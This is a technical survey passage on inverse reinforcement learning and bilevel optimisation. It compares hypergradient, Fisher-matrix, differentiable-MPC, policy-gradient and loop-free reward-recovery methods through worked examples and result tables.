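Penalty methods get the hypergradient from first derivatives alone. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, train two policies under the current reward. The first solves the ordinary inner problem. The second minimises

$$L_{\text{out}}(\eta)+\frac1w L_{\text{in}}(\eta,\theta),$$

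so it gives up a little reward to fit the demonstrations better. The smaller $w$ is, the closer it stays to the first policy. The gradient estimate is the difference between the two policies' expected totals of reward derivatives, first minus second, divided by $w$.

In the two-state example at $a=b=0$, the first policy goes Right with probability 0.5. With $w=0.1$, the second policy goes Right with probability 0.527, and the estimate is $(0.273,-0.246)$. With $w=0.01$, the estimate is $(0.297,-0.267)$, close to the exact $(0.3,-0.27)$. But dividing by a small $w$ magnifies sampling noise, by a factor of 100 when $w=0.01$.

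The algorithm updates both policies, their value estimates and the reward in a single loop. It also gradually removes the entropy bonus so that it eventually solves the original problem without entropy. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues prove that with a fixed bonus, the smallest squared gradient so far shrinks roughly like $k^{-1/3}$ after $k$ steps. If the bonus is gradually removed, the rate is $k^{-1/10}$, so a tenfold reduction can take ten billion times as many steps.

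The proof assumes that the Hessian is invertible at every policy, even though the algorithm never computes its inverse. This assumption fails for the paper's tabular softmax policies, because adding the same number to all of a state's parameters leaves the policy unchanged. Fixing one parameter per state would remove that redundancy, but the curvature in the two-state example would still pass through zero as it changes sign. The proof also assumes that the outer loss has bounded derivatives, which excludes the log-likelihood unless every action keeps some minimum probability.

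The experiments were on other bilevel problems, so they don't measure how well the method recovers an expert's reward. On a 10-by-10 grid where the outer problem was to place the goal, the algorithm converged to a better solution than methods that ignored part of the hypergradient or estimated it by finite differences. It also did better on a language-model task, generating cheerful tweets.

### Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix

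Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the implicit formula but replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to estimate. The score of an action is the gradient of its log-probability, $\nabla_\eta\log\pi_\eta(a\mid s)$. The Fisher information matrix averages products of scores over the learner's own trajectories:

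$$F=\mathbb E_{\pi_\eta}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\nabla_\eta\log\pi_\eta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\eta\log\pi_\eta(a_t\mid s_t)^{\top}\Bigr].$$

They prove that $H=\tau F$ at the inner solution, where $\tau$ is the weight on entropy. *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had already used a Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian for inner problems that fit a statistical model. Those problems usually have a fixed data set, whereas a policy changes its own data as it learns, so the identity needed a new proof.

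The identity requires an exact inner solution and a policy class rich enough to contain it. The two-state example shows why the solution must be exact. For the unfinished policy, the Fisher value is +0.20, but the true curvature is −0.17.

Sevriukov and colleagues express the richness condition as a requirement that the policy's distribution over whole paths exactly match one that weights each path by the exponential of its reward. They represent discounting as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the episode ends after each step, so the distributions must match for paths of every length. Comparing a path with the same path one step longer shows that the match requires $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{r(s,a)/\tau}$ at every state after the first. These probabilities add up to 1 only for special rewards, so for most rewards even the richest policy class fails the condition.

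Fortunately, the identity holds under a weaker condition. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal soft policy. Subtracting the soft Bellman equation for $\pi$ from the one for $\pi^*$, and following the difference forward in time, gives

$$L_{\text{in}}(\pi)-L_{\text{in}}(\pi^*)=\tau\,\mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

At each state, the KL divergence between a policy and $\pi^*$ is zero only when the two are the same. Near $\pi^*$ it is quadratic in the change in parameters, and its curvature is the Fisher matrix for that state. Summing over states gives $H=\tau F$. This result therefore only requires the policy class to contain $\pi^*$, and the transitions can be random.

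To find $v$, Sevriukov and colleagues solve $(\tau F+\lambda I)v=\nabla_\eta L_{\text{out}}$, where the damping $\lambda$ keeps the system stable. They avoid storing $F$ by compressing the scores, as they arrive, into a sketch of $m$ rows. After every $m$ new scores, the program combines them with the existing rows, keeps the $m$ strongest directions, and corrects for what it discards. With 10,000 policy parameters and $m=64$, the sketch holds 640,000 numbers, while $F$ would hold 100 million.

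### Does this give a different gradient?

For maximum-likelihood IRL, the outer loss at the inner solution is the negative log-likelihood as a function of $\theta$. Zeng and colleagues had already shown that its gradient is the learner's discounted total of reward derivatives minus the expert's. The hypergradient is the derivative of the same function, so the two gradients are equal when the inner solution is exact. An entropy weight $\tau$ other than 1 only divides both by $\tau$. In the two-state example, both methods give $(0.3,-0.27)$.

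The Fisher version gives the same result even if the policy hasn't converged, provided the policy has a separate parameter for each state and action. Let $d_E(s)$ and $d_\pi(s)$ be the discounted visits of the expert and the learner. The outer gradient for the parameter of $(s,a)$ is $d_E(s)\,(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s))$. Solving $\tau Fv=\nabla_\eta L_{\text{out}}$ gives, up to a constant in each state,

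$$v(s,a)=-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)}\,\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Let $\Psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total of reward derivatives after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$. Multiplying by $-B^\top$ gives

$$-B^\top v=-\frac1\tau\sum_{s,a}d_E(s)\bigl(\pi_E(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\bigr)\Psi^\pi(s,a).$$

By the performance difference lemma, this sum equals the expert's total of reward derivatives minus the learner's. The calculation requires only that the learner sometimes visits the expert's states, not that $\pi$ is optimal, so the Fisher matrix doesn't correct for an unfinished inner solve.

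In practice, the extra steps can make the gradient worse. Damping of $\lambda=1$ shrinks the two-state gradient to a fifth, and in larger problems it shrinks some directions more than others. The Fisher method also evaluates reward derivatives only along the learner's paths and uses the demonstrations only to compute the policy's scores. If the learner never reaches a state the expert visits, the method can raise the reward there only if the reward network links that state to states the learner does reach, whereas the simple formula raises it directly.

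With a neural network policy, the two estimates can differ because states share parameters. The solve then fits the ratio of expert to learner behaviour as closely as the network's scores allow, which might reduce noise or add bias. The formula is most useful for an outer loss other than the likelihood, such as squared error, because the simple gradient no longer applies.

### CartPole and a linear-quadratic task

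Sevriukov and colleagues compared their method with single-loop ML-IRL on CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, and on a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a linear system with a quadratic cost. They ran each method for 24 hours, then trained a new policy from scratch on each recovered reward. Rank correlation measures how closely the learned reward's ordering of trajectories matches the true reward's. The table gives time and memory for sketches with 8 rows on CartPole and 32 on LQR.

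| Task and measure | ML-IRL | Full Fisher matrix | Fisher sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: true return (expert 500) | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| CartPole: negative log-likelihood | 331.2 | 281.5 | 183.4 |
| CartPole: rank correlation | 0.892 | 0.901 | 0.870 |
| CartPole: seconds per outer step | 510 | 1,464 | 1,132 |
| CartPole: peak memory (MB) | 646 | 645 | 662 |
| LQR: true return (expert −23.2) | −25.4 | −36.8 | −28.6 |
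| LQR: negative log-likelihood | 248.3 | 284.6 | 252.4 |
| LQR: rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.972 |
| LQR: seconds per outer step | 54 | 1,038 | 996 |
| LQR: peak memory (MB) | 780 | 930 | 725 |

On LQR, ML-IRL earned the most reward and fitted the expert's actions best, although the sketch was close behind. The sketch had the best rank correlation on LQR and the worst on CartPole, where its advantage was a much better fit to the expert's actions. It used about a fifth less memory than the full matrix on LQR, but memory measurements varied by around 100 MB or more between runs.

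On LQR, an outer step took about 18 times as long with the sketch as with ML-IRL. That allows roughly 90 steps in 24 hours instead of 1,600, so each step with the sketch achieved far more. But the sketch and the full matrix took about the same time per step, which suggests that most of that time went to work they share, such as the inner solve. The comparison therefore can't show whether the Fisher calculation or the fuller inner solve helped. A useful test would combine full inner solves with the simple gradient, since in theory the two gradients agree.

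The results are also sensitive to damping. With the full matrix, the final outer loss was 206 at $\lambda=0.01$, 428 at 0.1, 185 at 1 and 502 at 10. This irregular pattern probably reflects noise between runs as well as damping. In a separate test with $\lambda=0.001$, all four sketch sizes reached a lower loss than the full matrix, with the lowest at 64 rows.

### When the inner problem is a trajectory

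In continuous control, the inner problem is often to find the trajectory that minimizes a cost function for a robot or vehicle with known dynamics. The cost function's parameters are unknown, and the outer loss is usually the squared distance between the planned trajectory and the demonstration. The likelihood shortcut doesn't apply to this loss, so the learner has to differentiate through the solution.

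A likelihood is still possible here. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses the path model from maximum entropy IRL and compares sampled trajectories with the expert's. It also tests replacing the sampling with an optimiser. Trajectory optimisers often find only a local optimum, so it also matters whether an expert must be globally optimal. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) addresses learning from experts who are only locally optimal.

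The calculation is short enough to do by hand for a cart 10 metres from a mark. In each of two steps, the cart moves by $u_t$, so its position is $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$. It minimises

$$\tfrac12\bigl(u_0^2+q\,x_1^2+u_1^2+q\,x_2^2\bigr),$$

where $q$ is the unknown cost of being away from the mark. Setting the derivatives with respect to the two moves to zero gives

$$u_0+q\,x_1+q\,x_2=0,\qquad u_1+q\,x_2=0.$$

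If the learner guesses $q=1$, the solution is $u_0=-6$ and $u_1=-2$, which moves the cart from 10 to 4 to 2. The expert has $q=2$ and moves the cart from 10 to 2.73 to 0.91.

Now differentiate the two conditions with respect to $q$. Write $U_t$ and $X_t$ for the derivatives of the moves and positions:

$$U_0+q X_1+q X_2+x_1+x_2=0,\qquad U_1+q X_2+x_2=0.$$

The starting position is fixed at $X_0=0$, so $X_1=U_0$ and $X_2=X_1+U_1$. With the numbers above, the solution is $U_0=-2$, $U_1=0$ and $X_1=X_2=-2$. Raising $q$ slightly makes the first move longer and brings both later positions closer to the mark.

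The outer loss is half the squared error in position. The errors are 1.27 and 1.09, so the loss is 1.40 and the hypergradient is $-2\times1.27-2\times1.09=-4.73$. A descent step of size 0.2 raises $q$ to 1.95 and cuts the loss to about 0.002.

The equations for $U$ and $X$ are the optimality conditions of a control problem with the same dynamics and quadratic terms, a zero initial state, and the linear terms $x_1X_1+x_2X_2$ added to the cost. *Pontryagin Differentiable Programming* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) generalises this to nonlinear systems. It differentiates Pontryagin's principle, a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory satisfies, to obtain an auxiliary linear-quadratic problem whose solution is the derivative of the trajectory. One backward sweep and one forward sweep solve this problem.

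*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (Amos, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) puts the loss into the linear terms instead. For the cart, this replaces $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the auxiliary cost with the errors 1.27 and 1.09. The solution has positions $d_1=-0.727$ and $d_2=-0.909$, and the hypergradient is $d_1x_1+d_2x_2=-4.73$ as before. This version needs only one backward solve, however many cost parameters there are. The matrix is the same as in the planning problem, so the program can reuse its factorisation.

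They designed this method for model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, and plans again. For nonlinear systems, the solver repeatedly approximates the problem by a linear-quadratic one, and the method differentiates the last approximation. They describe this derivative as exact once the solver has converged, but the approximation linearises the dynamics and so omits their curvature, which the exact derivative includes and Jin and colleagues keep. If the solver stops before converging, the gradient will usually be wrong.

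### How well did it recover costs?

Amos and colleagues first learned the dynamics of a small linear system from an expert's controls, with the cost already known. Four of eight runs found the true parameters, and the other four got stuck in local minima. The outer loss may be nonconvex even when the inner problem is convex.

On pendulum and cart-pole tasks, they also learned a cost made up of a goal and weights on the distance from it. They imitated the expert much better than a neural network in nearly every case and often recovered the true cost. Learning the goal and the weights together was unstable, so they switched between learning one and learning the other every ten passes through the data.

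Jin and colleagues learned costs and dynamics for a cart-pole, a two-link robot arm and a quadrotor. Their method had a lower imitation loss than either a cloned neural policy or a method that fits the optimality conditions directly. They fixed the weight on control effort, because multiplying the whole cost by a constant doesn't change the optimal trajectory. On the arm, they also learned a neural network cost and imitated the expert better than GAIL did. Their method guarantees only local minima.

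They report that their derivative is 1,000 times faster to compute than differentiable MPC on a pendulum, and that its computation time grows linearly with the horizon, while that of differentiable MPC grows at least quadratically. The quadratic growth applies to a solver that treats the whole trajectory as one large matrix. Amos and colleagues describe a recursion over time steps whose computation time also grows linearly, so much of the measured gap probably comes from the implementation.

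### Faster solvers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has reduced the computation needed for these derivatives enough to run on onboard computers. In *RapidDOC*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reuse the factorisation from the planning step even when it doesn't quite match the matrix in the derivative, for example because it comes from a slightly earlier iteration. They take its answer as a first guess, check it against the correct equation, and refine it if the error is too large. They handle limits on states and controls with a smooth barrier term that grows as the trajectory approaches a limit.

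They learned five or six cost weights per task from demonstrations and compared their solver with three others. SafePDP is a later version of Jin and colleagues' method, and acados is an open-source control package. The table shows the median time in milliseconds for one planning step and its derivative during closed-loop learning.

| Task | RapidDOC | SafePDP | CasADi | acados |
|---|---|---|---|---|
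| CartPole | 0.91 | 8.97 | 8.59 | 5.40 |
| Quadrotor | 1.86 | 8.80 | 7.69 | 5.34 |
| Robot arm | 1.60 | 8.81 | 7.76 | 2.69 |

All the methods learned about equally well, so the gain is in speed. The derivative takes little compute because each time step interacts directly only with its neighbours, which lets a solver work through the trajectory step by step. The Hessian of a neural network policy lacks this structure. In these tasks, the learner was given the expert's dynamics and constraints and the correct form of the cost function, which made recovery easier.

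Zhu and colleagues learned four cost weights for a small vehicle driving a figure eight. They trained in simulation and transferred the controller to the real vehicle without further changes. The real vehicle's median tracking error fell from 22.75 to 6.09 centimetres, based on three runs before learning and two after.

Other recent work uses the same derivatives mainly to train controllers rather than to recover an expert's cost. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU* (2026) combines them with reinforcement learning, where the outer loss measures success at a task. *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) differentiates trajectories planned inside a learned world model. In *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), a neural network outputs the costs and targets for an MPC planner, which chooses the action. Planning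 on graphics processors makes this practical, but it still takes more computation than running an ordinary network. Because the network can output different costs in each situation, they need not describe a single goal that a person could identify or reuse elsewhere.

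## Can the inner solve be avoided altogether?

The planner in each outer step computes how an agent would behave under the current reward. But the demonstrations already show how an agent behaves under the true reward, so a learner can try to estimate the expert's policy or Q-function from them, then look for a reward that fits the estimate. These methods never plan for a candidate reward, but each replaces the planner with another assumption.

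### Rewards that leave the expert nothing to improve

No small change to an optimal policy can increase its total reward. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, used this fact in a method called gradient inverse reinforcement learning (GIRL). Let $\eta$ be the parameters of the expert's policy and $\mu_i(\eta)$ the expected discounted total of feature $i$. With a linear reward, the expert's value is $\sum_i w_i\mu_i(\eta)$, and its gradient with respect to the policy is

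$$\nabla_\eta V=Dw,\qquad D=\bigl[\nabla_\eta\mu_1,\dots,\nabla_\eta\mu_q\bigr].$$

This gradient should be zero under the true weights. GIRL therefore chooses the weights that make it shortest:

$$\min_w\lVert Dw\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i w_i=1.$$

The constraints exclude the all-zero reward and fix the scale. The learner can estimate each column of $D$ from the expert's trajectories alone, using a standard policy gradient formula:

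$$\nabla_\eta\mu_i=\mathbb E_E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi_i(s_t,a_t)\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_\eta\log\pi_\eta(a_l\mid s_l)\Bigr].$$

The cart from the previous section shows how this works. It starts 10 metres from a mark and makes two moves, and the expert's cost of being away from the mark is $q=2$ relative to effort. The expert's first move covers a fraction 0.727 of the remaining distance, and the second covers 0.667. Raising the first fraction slightly increases the total squared effort at a rate of 121.2 and reduces the total squared distance at a rate of 60.6. For the second fraction, the rates are 9.9 and 5.0. These effects cancel only if distance counts twice as much as effort, so the learner gives effort a weight of 1/3 and distance a weight of 2/3, which recovers $q=2$ without planning any trajectories.

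The problem is convex when the reward is linear in its parameters. A reward that is convex in its parameters doesn't guarantee this, contrary to what Pirotta and Restelli state. In the two-state example, suppose Left earns $\omega^2$ and going Right is worth 1. The policy gradient is proportional to $1-\omega^2$, so its square is zero at $\omega=1$ and $\omega=-1$ but positive at $\omega=0$.

For linear rewards, one can also find the weights directly from the null space of $D^\top D$. On a linear control task with five dimensions and 1,000 demonstrations, this took about 1.7 seconds, while iterative minimisation took between 257 and 3,613 seconds, depending on the gradient estimator. The estimator also affects accuracy. On a two-dimensional version of the task, the simplest estimator was less accurate with 1,000 trajectories than a version with a variance-reducing baseline was with 10.

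### When a zero gradient misleads

A zero gradient doesn't imply that the policy is optimal. If both weights in the cart example change sign, the gradients still cancel, but the expert's policy is now the worst possible one. GIRL rules this out by requiring non-negative weights. Pirotta and Restelli say that this restriction loses no generality, but the user must then know whether each feature is good or bad. Including every feature and its negative doesn't help, because equal weights on the pair cancel and make the gradient zero for any policy.

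*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) uses second derivatives to address this problem. The method constructs a set of features for which the expert's policy gradient is zero, so the user doesn't have to supply any. Among the rewards these features can represent, it picks the one that most penalises departures from the expert's policy. In *On the use of the policy gradient and Hessian* (2020), the same researchers report that agents learned faster with the recovered rewards than with the true ones. This makes the recovered rewards useful for training but suggests that they differ from the expert's.

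GIRL also has trouble with experts that act randomly. The expert in the two-state example goes Right 80 per cent of the time. An agent that maximises only reward would mix two actions only if they had equal value, so GIRL infers that $0.9b=a$ and treats the expert as indifferent. Under the soft likelihood, the same behaviour gives $0.9b-a\approx1.39$. GIRL would give the same answer if an entropy bonus were added to the expert's value, but the bonus would also fix the scale of the reward, so the weights could no longer be constrained to sum to 1. The problem doesn't arise in the linear control tasks, where the policy's noise is fixed and only its mean depends on $\eta$.

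If the expert always goes Right, a softmax policy has zero gradient under every reward. Pirotta and Restelli suggest adding noise to a deterministic policy or using a known model of the environment.

Some features make the problem degenerate. A constant feature has the same total under every policy, so giving it all the weight makes the gradient zero without explaining the expert's behavior. Pirotta and Restelli remove constant, unused and linearly dependent features beforehand. This doesn't help when there are more features than policy parameters, since many rewards then give a zero gradient whatever the expert does. Their mountain-car test has 49 reward features and nine policy parameters, three for each of three actions, so at least 40 independent directions in the space of weights have no effect on the gradient. Pirotta and Restelli choose among the solutions by preferring rewards that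 use few features.

Even so, with the fewest demonstrations, a policy trained on the recovered reward reached the goal sooner than policies from four other methods. With more demonstrations, it ranked in the middle because the learned reward favoured approaching the goal slowly.

Errors in the cloned policy also carry over to the reward. Suppose the learner estimates the cart's first fraction as 0.70 instead of 0.727. GIRL then gives $q=1.70$, so an error of less than 4 per cent in the policy causes an error of 15 per cent in the reward. The fit still looks nearly perfect, because the remaining gradient has a length of 0.66, compared with 114 for effort alone.

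Pirotta and Restelli bound the error from noisy gradients, assuming the expert's policy is known. If each feature's gradient is off by at most $\bar\epsilon$, the recovered weights differ from the expert's by at most

$$\sqrt{2\Bigl(1-\sqrt{1-(\bar\epsilon/\bar\rho)^2}\Bigr)},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the convex hull of the estimated gradients. If $\bar\epsilon$ is a tenth of $\bar\rho$, the bound is about 0.1. If the two are equal, it is $\sqrt2$, the largest distance between any two permitted sets of weights, and guarantees nothing. Small errors can therefore do great damage when the feature gradients nearly line up.

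### Noisy gradients and experts who are still learning

A natural improvement is to give precise gradient estimates more weight than noisy ones. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, turn GIRL into a constrained likelihood problem. Their method, Σ-GIRL, also groups experts who share a reward. It uses the covariance of the estimated gradients. *LiMIIRL* (2021) points out that estimating this covariance requires more than one trajectory per expert and a prohibitive amount of memory. With 1,000 policy parameters and ten features, $D$ has 10,000 entries and its full covariance matrix has 100 million.

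An expert who is still learning has a policy gradient that isn't zero, and this turns out to be more informative. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the observed agent improves its policy by gradient steps. Each change in its parameters, $\Delta_t$, should then equal $\alpha_tD_tw$, where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. Least squares gives the weights in closed form:

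$$\hat w=\Bigl(\sum_t\alpha_t^2D_t^\top D_t\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_t\alpha_tD_t^\top\Delta_t.$$

Suppose a learner controls the cart, starts with both fractions at 0.5, and uses a learning rate of 0.001. Its first step raises the fractions by 0.175 and 0.025. These two numbers determine both cost weights, 1 for effort and 2 for distance, including their signs and scale. If the learning rate is unknown, they determine only the ratio of the weights.

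The practical algorithm, LOGEL, clones the policy at each stage of learning, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and estimating the weights. Observing more learning steps averages out some of the noise, but Ramponi and colleagues note that errors in the estimated gradients also cause a bias that only more trajectories per step can remove. This bias had little effect in their grid experiments.

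On a grid with five kinds of region, LOGEL recovered the reward weights of four learners, although some, such as Q-learning, don't follow a policy gradient. An earlier method, which assumes that the learner's policy improves steadily, failed on the policy gradient learner. LOGEL also found useful rewards on two MuJoCo tasks, while the earlier method failed on Hopper. LOGEL had an advantage in the MuJoCo comparison, because it used hand-chosen features while the earlier method had to learn a neural network reward.

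### Reading the reward off a Q-function

Value iteration starts with a reward and takes many sweeps to find the Q-function. Going in the other direction requires only a subtraction:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Any Q-function is the optimal soft Q-function for the reward $r_Q$, so the learner can adjust Q directly and never has to solve for it. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, substitute $r_Q$ into the maximum entropy objective. With their most common penalty on the reward, and written as a discounted sum, IQ-Learn maximises

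$$\mathbb E_E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r_Q(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]-\mathbb E[V(s_0)]-\frac1{4\alpha}\,\mathbb E_E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r_Q(s_t,a_t)^2\Bigr].$$

The objective is provably concave in Q, with a single optimum, but it may still be non-concave in the weights of a network that represents Q.

The first two terms are the soft likelihood from earlier, the expert's return minus the soft value of the starting state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that they only fit the softmax of Q to the expert's actions. Without the penalty, IQ-Learn is therefore behavioural cloning with Q-values as the policy's parameters. The penalty brings in the dynamics by linking the Q-values in one state to the values of the states that follow.

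With only a few discrete actions, a program can compute $V$ exactly and needs no separate policy. With continuous actions it can't, so Garg and colleagues train an actor with Soft Actor-Critic and alternate between updating the actor and $Q$. This reintroduces policy optimisation into the loop, although there is no separate reward to update. The online version also runs the learner in the environment and draws half of its training data from these runs.

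With one demonstration per task, IQ-Learn earned at least 92 per cent of the expert's score on five MuJoCo tasks. It also matched the expert on Acrobot, a simple swing-up task, from one recorded trajectory and without interacting with the environment. However, scores for the same method and task vary a lot between papers. On Humanoid, Garg and colleagues report 233 for GAIL, while Zeng and colleagues later reported 3,016. On Hopper, Garg and colleagues report 3,546 for IQ-Learn, while Zeng and colleagues reported 2,981.

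### Does the reward survive a change of dynamics?

Many Q-functions give the same policy, and the penalty favors those with small rewards. Kang argues that this bias is not evidence about what the expert wanted.

In the two-state example, suppose neither Left nor Right gives an immediate reward, and the second state gives 1.54. A soft agent then goes Right 80 per cent of the time. If IQ-Learn can assign a reward to all three actions and the penalty is very light, it matches this behaviour with rewards of −0.94 for Left, 0.23 for Right and 0.23 in the second state. It spreads the reward over the whole route because that keeps the squared rewards small.

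If going Right no longer led to the second state, the true reward would give no reason to prefer either action, so the expert would choose each half the time. An agent trained on the recovered reward would still go Right 76 per cent of the time.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that IQ-Learn's rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and can't simply be reused in other environments. They offer a variant whose reward depends only on the state, and suggest training a separate reward model on the learned Q-function as future work. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) describes this dependence on dynamics as a common problem in IRL. But in Zeng and colleagues' test with the disabled ant, IQ-Learn's reward transferred far less well than single-loop ML-IRL's.

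Within the training environment, the rewards can be good. Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward on Hopper.

Another alternative to the penalty is to use known rewards. Kang describes GLADIUS, a method he helped to develop, which requires knowing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. For a shopper, the anchor might be buying nothing. The expert's choices determine the differences between Q-values in a state, and the Bellman equation for the anchor determines their level. GLADIUS fits both at once and then computes the other rewards from the Q-values.

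In the two-state example, if the user knows that Left has a reward of 0 and the second state has a reward of 1.54, GLADIUS recovers the correct immediate reward for Right, $1.39-0.9\times1.54=0$. If the user wrongly assumes that the second state has a reward of 0, GLADIUS assigns Right a reward of 1.39.

GLADIUS also corrects a bias in IQ-Learn's penalty that appears when transitions are random. Squaring an error computed from one sampled next state adds, on average, $\gamma^2$ times the variance of that state's value. If the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, this term is about 20 at a discount of 0.9, and the learner can reduce it by making the values of the next states more alike. GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the average next value and uses that prediction to subtract the excess.

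### From a diffusion policy to a reward

With continuous actions, a policy also shows how its probability changes as an action shifts slightly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, use this to recover a reward in three stages, each of which runs once. Their soft agent earns a bonus for staying close to a reference policy $\nu$, weighted by $\tau$, so its policy is

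$$\pi(a\mid s)=\nu(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau}.$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the action removes $V(s)$, which doesn't depend on the action:

$$\nabla_a\log\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla_a\log\nu(a\mid s)+\tfrac1\tau\nabla_aQ(s,a).$$

If the reference policy is uniform, its term is zero, and the gradient of the log-policy gives the gradient of Q. We can estimate this gradient with a diffusion policy, a form of behavioural cloning in which a network learns to remove random noise from the expert's actions. The predicted noise, rescaled and with its sign reversed, is the estimate, and it points towards more probable actions.

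Suppose the expert's steering angle in some state has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25. At an angle of 1.5, the slope of the log-probability is 2. With $\tau=1$, integrating the slope over the angle gives $Q=-2(a-2)^2$ plus an unknown constant. The spread of the expert's actions shows how much a steering error lowers $Q$, but not how good it is to be in that state.

The method, LFIRL, proceeds as follows.

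1. It trains a Q-network to match the slopes and to value each expert action above nearby actions by a set margin. It then fits a network for $V$, using actions from the reference policy.
2. It learns an offset $b(s)$ for each state, then fits $V$ again to the corrected Q-values.
3. It trains a reward network to predict $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ from the state and action.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine the offset. LFIRL chooses the one that minimises the average of

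$$\bigl[Q(s,a)+b(s)-\gamma\bigl(V(s')+b(s')\bigr)\bigr]^2,$$

with a small extra penalty on $b(s)$ itself. The expression in brackets is the implied reward, so this is the same preference for small rewards as in IQ-Learn, and the result again depends on the training dynamics. States where an episode ends provide some real information, because their value must be zero. Removing the offset made the results worse on all the tasks tested.

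The margin is another preference that doesn't come from the demonstrations. In the steering example, an angle of 2.2 is worth only 0.08 less than an angle of 2, so a margin of 1 between them would distort the slopes. On the smallest maze tested, policies trained on the recovered reward succeeded 98 per cent of the time with a margin of 1, but only 57 per cent with 0.5 and 61 per cent with 2. More diffusion noise also hurts, because it flattens the distribution of actions and makes the estimated slopes too small.

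LFIRL's performance also depends on the reference policy. On Hopper, it scored 3,414 with a uniform reference and 3,868 with a Gaussian one, but the uniform reference did better on Walker2d. Chen and colleagues point out that demonstrations alone can't generally separate an unknown reference policy from the reward, so the user has to supply one. Training is entirely offline, but someone has to collect a second data set of trajectories from that policy.

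### How much time does removing the loop save?

Chen and colleagues compared LFIRL with eight methods on three mazes, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, a block-pushing task called Push-T, and a robot hand turning a pen. The table shows average training times in hours. LFIRL's time includes training the diffusion policy.

| Method | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze | Kitchen | Push-T | Pen |
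|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL (single loop) | 9.76 | 13.80 | 13.33 | 18.42 | 9.50 | 18.52 |
| IQ-Learn | 6.88 | 10.10 | 10.88 | 13.72 | 8.55 | 14.88 |
| DIFO | 2.47 | 7.05 | 7.73 | 7.40 | 4.05 | 10.83 |
| DRAIL | 1.70 | 2.65 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 1.95 | 7.50 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 3.09 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 6.83 | 2.10 | 6.53 |
| CLARE | 5.86 | 5.98 | 6.67 | 7.80 | 3.20 | 3.79 |
| ValueDICE | 4.66 | 4.87 | 5.17 | 5.91 | 5.30 | 4.71 |
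| LFIRL | 0.43 | 1.07 | 1.80 | 1.87 | 0.62 | 1.71 |

DIFO and DRAIL are adversarial methods that use diffusion models. The three methods above LFIRL in the table train on recorded data. AIRL, the eighth baseline, was the fastest of the baselines on the small maze (1.38 hours) and Push-T (1.57 hours).

Single-loop ML-IRL was the slowest online method on all six tasks, taking 7 to 23 times as long as LFIRL. IQ-Learn was second slowest on most of them, probably because these tasks have continuous actions and it still has to train an actor. LFIRL was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest baseline on each task.

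These ratios depend heavily on how Chen and colleagues set the budget. They timed each method on a fixed amount of data, not on how long it took to reach a given quality of reward, so a method that found a good reward early still had to use up its budget. Steps also differ between methods, since a step is an interaction with the environment for the online methods and a transition drawn from a data set for the offline ones.

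The times also exclude the full reinforcement learning run needed before anything can act on LFIRL's reward. ML-IRL returns a policy along with its reward, while LFIRL returns only a reward. Chen and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic for this extra run when they evaluated the mazes and the kitchen. For someone who wants a controller, the time saved is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

They also compared each learned reward with the true one on the same states and actions. The table gives Pearson correlations, with the average rank correlation in the last column.

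| Method | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze | Kitchen | Push-T | Pen | Average | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ML-IRL | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
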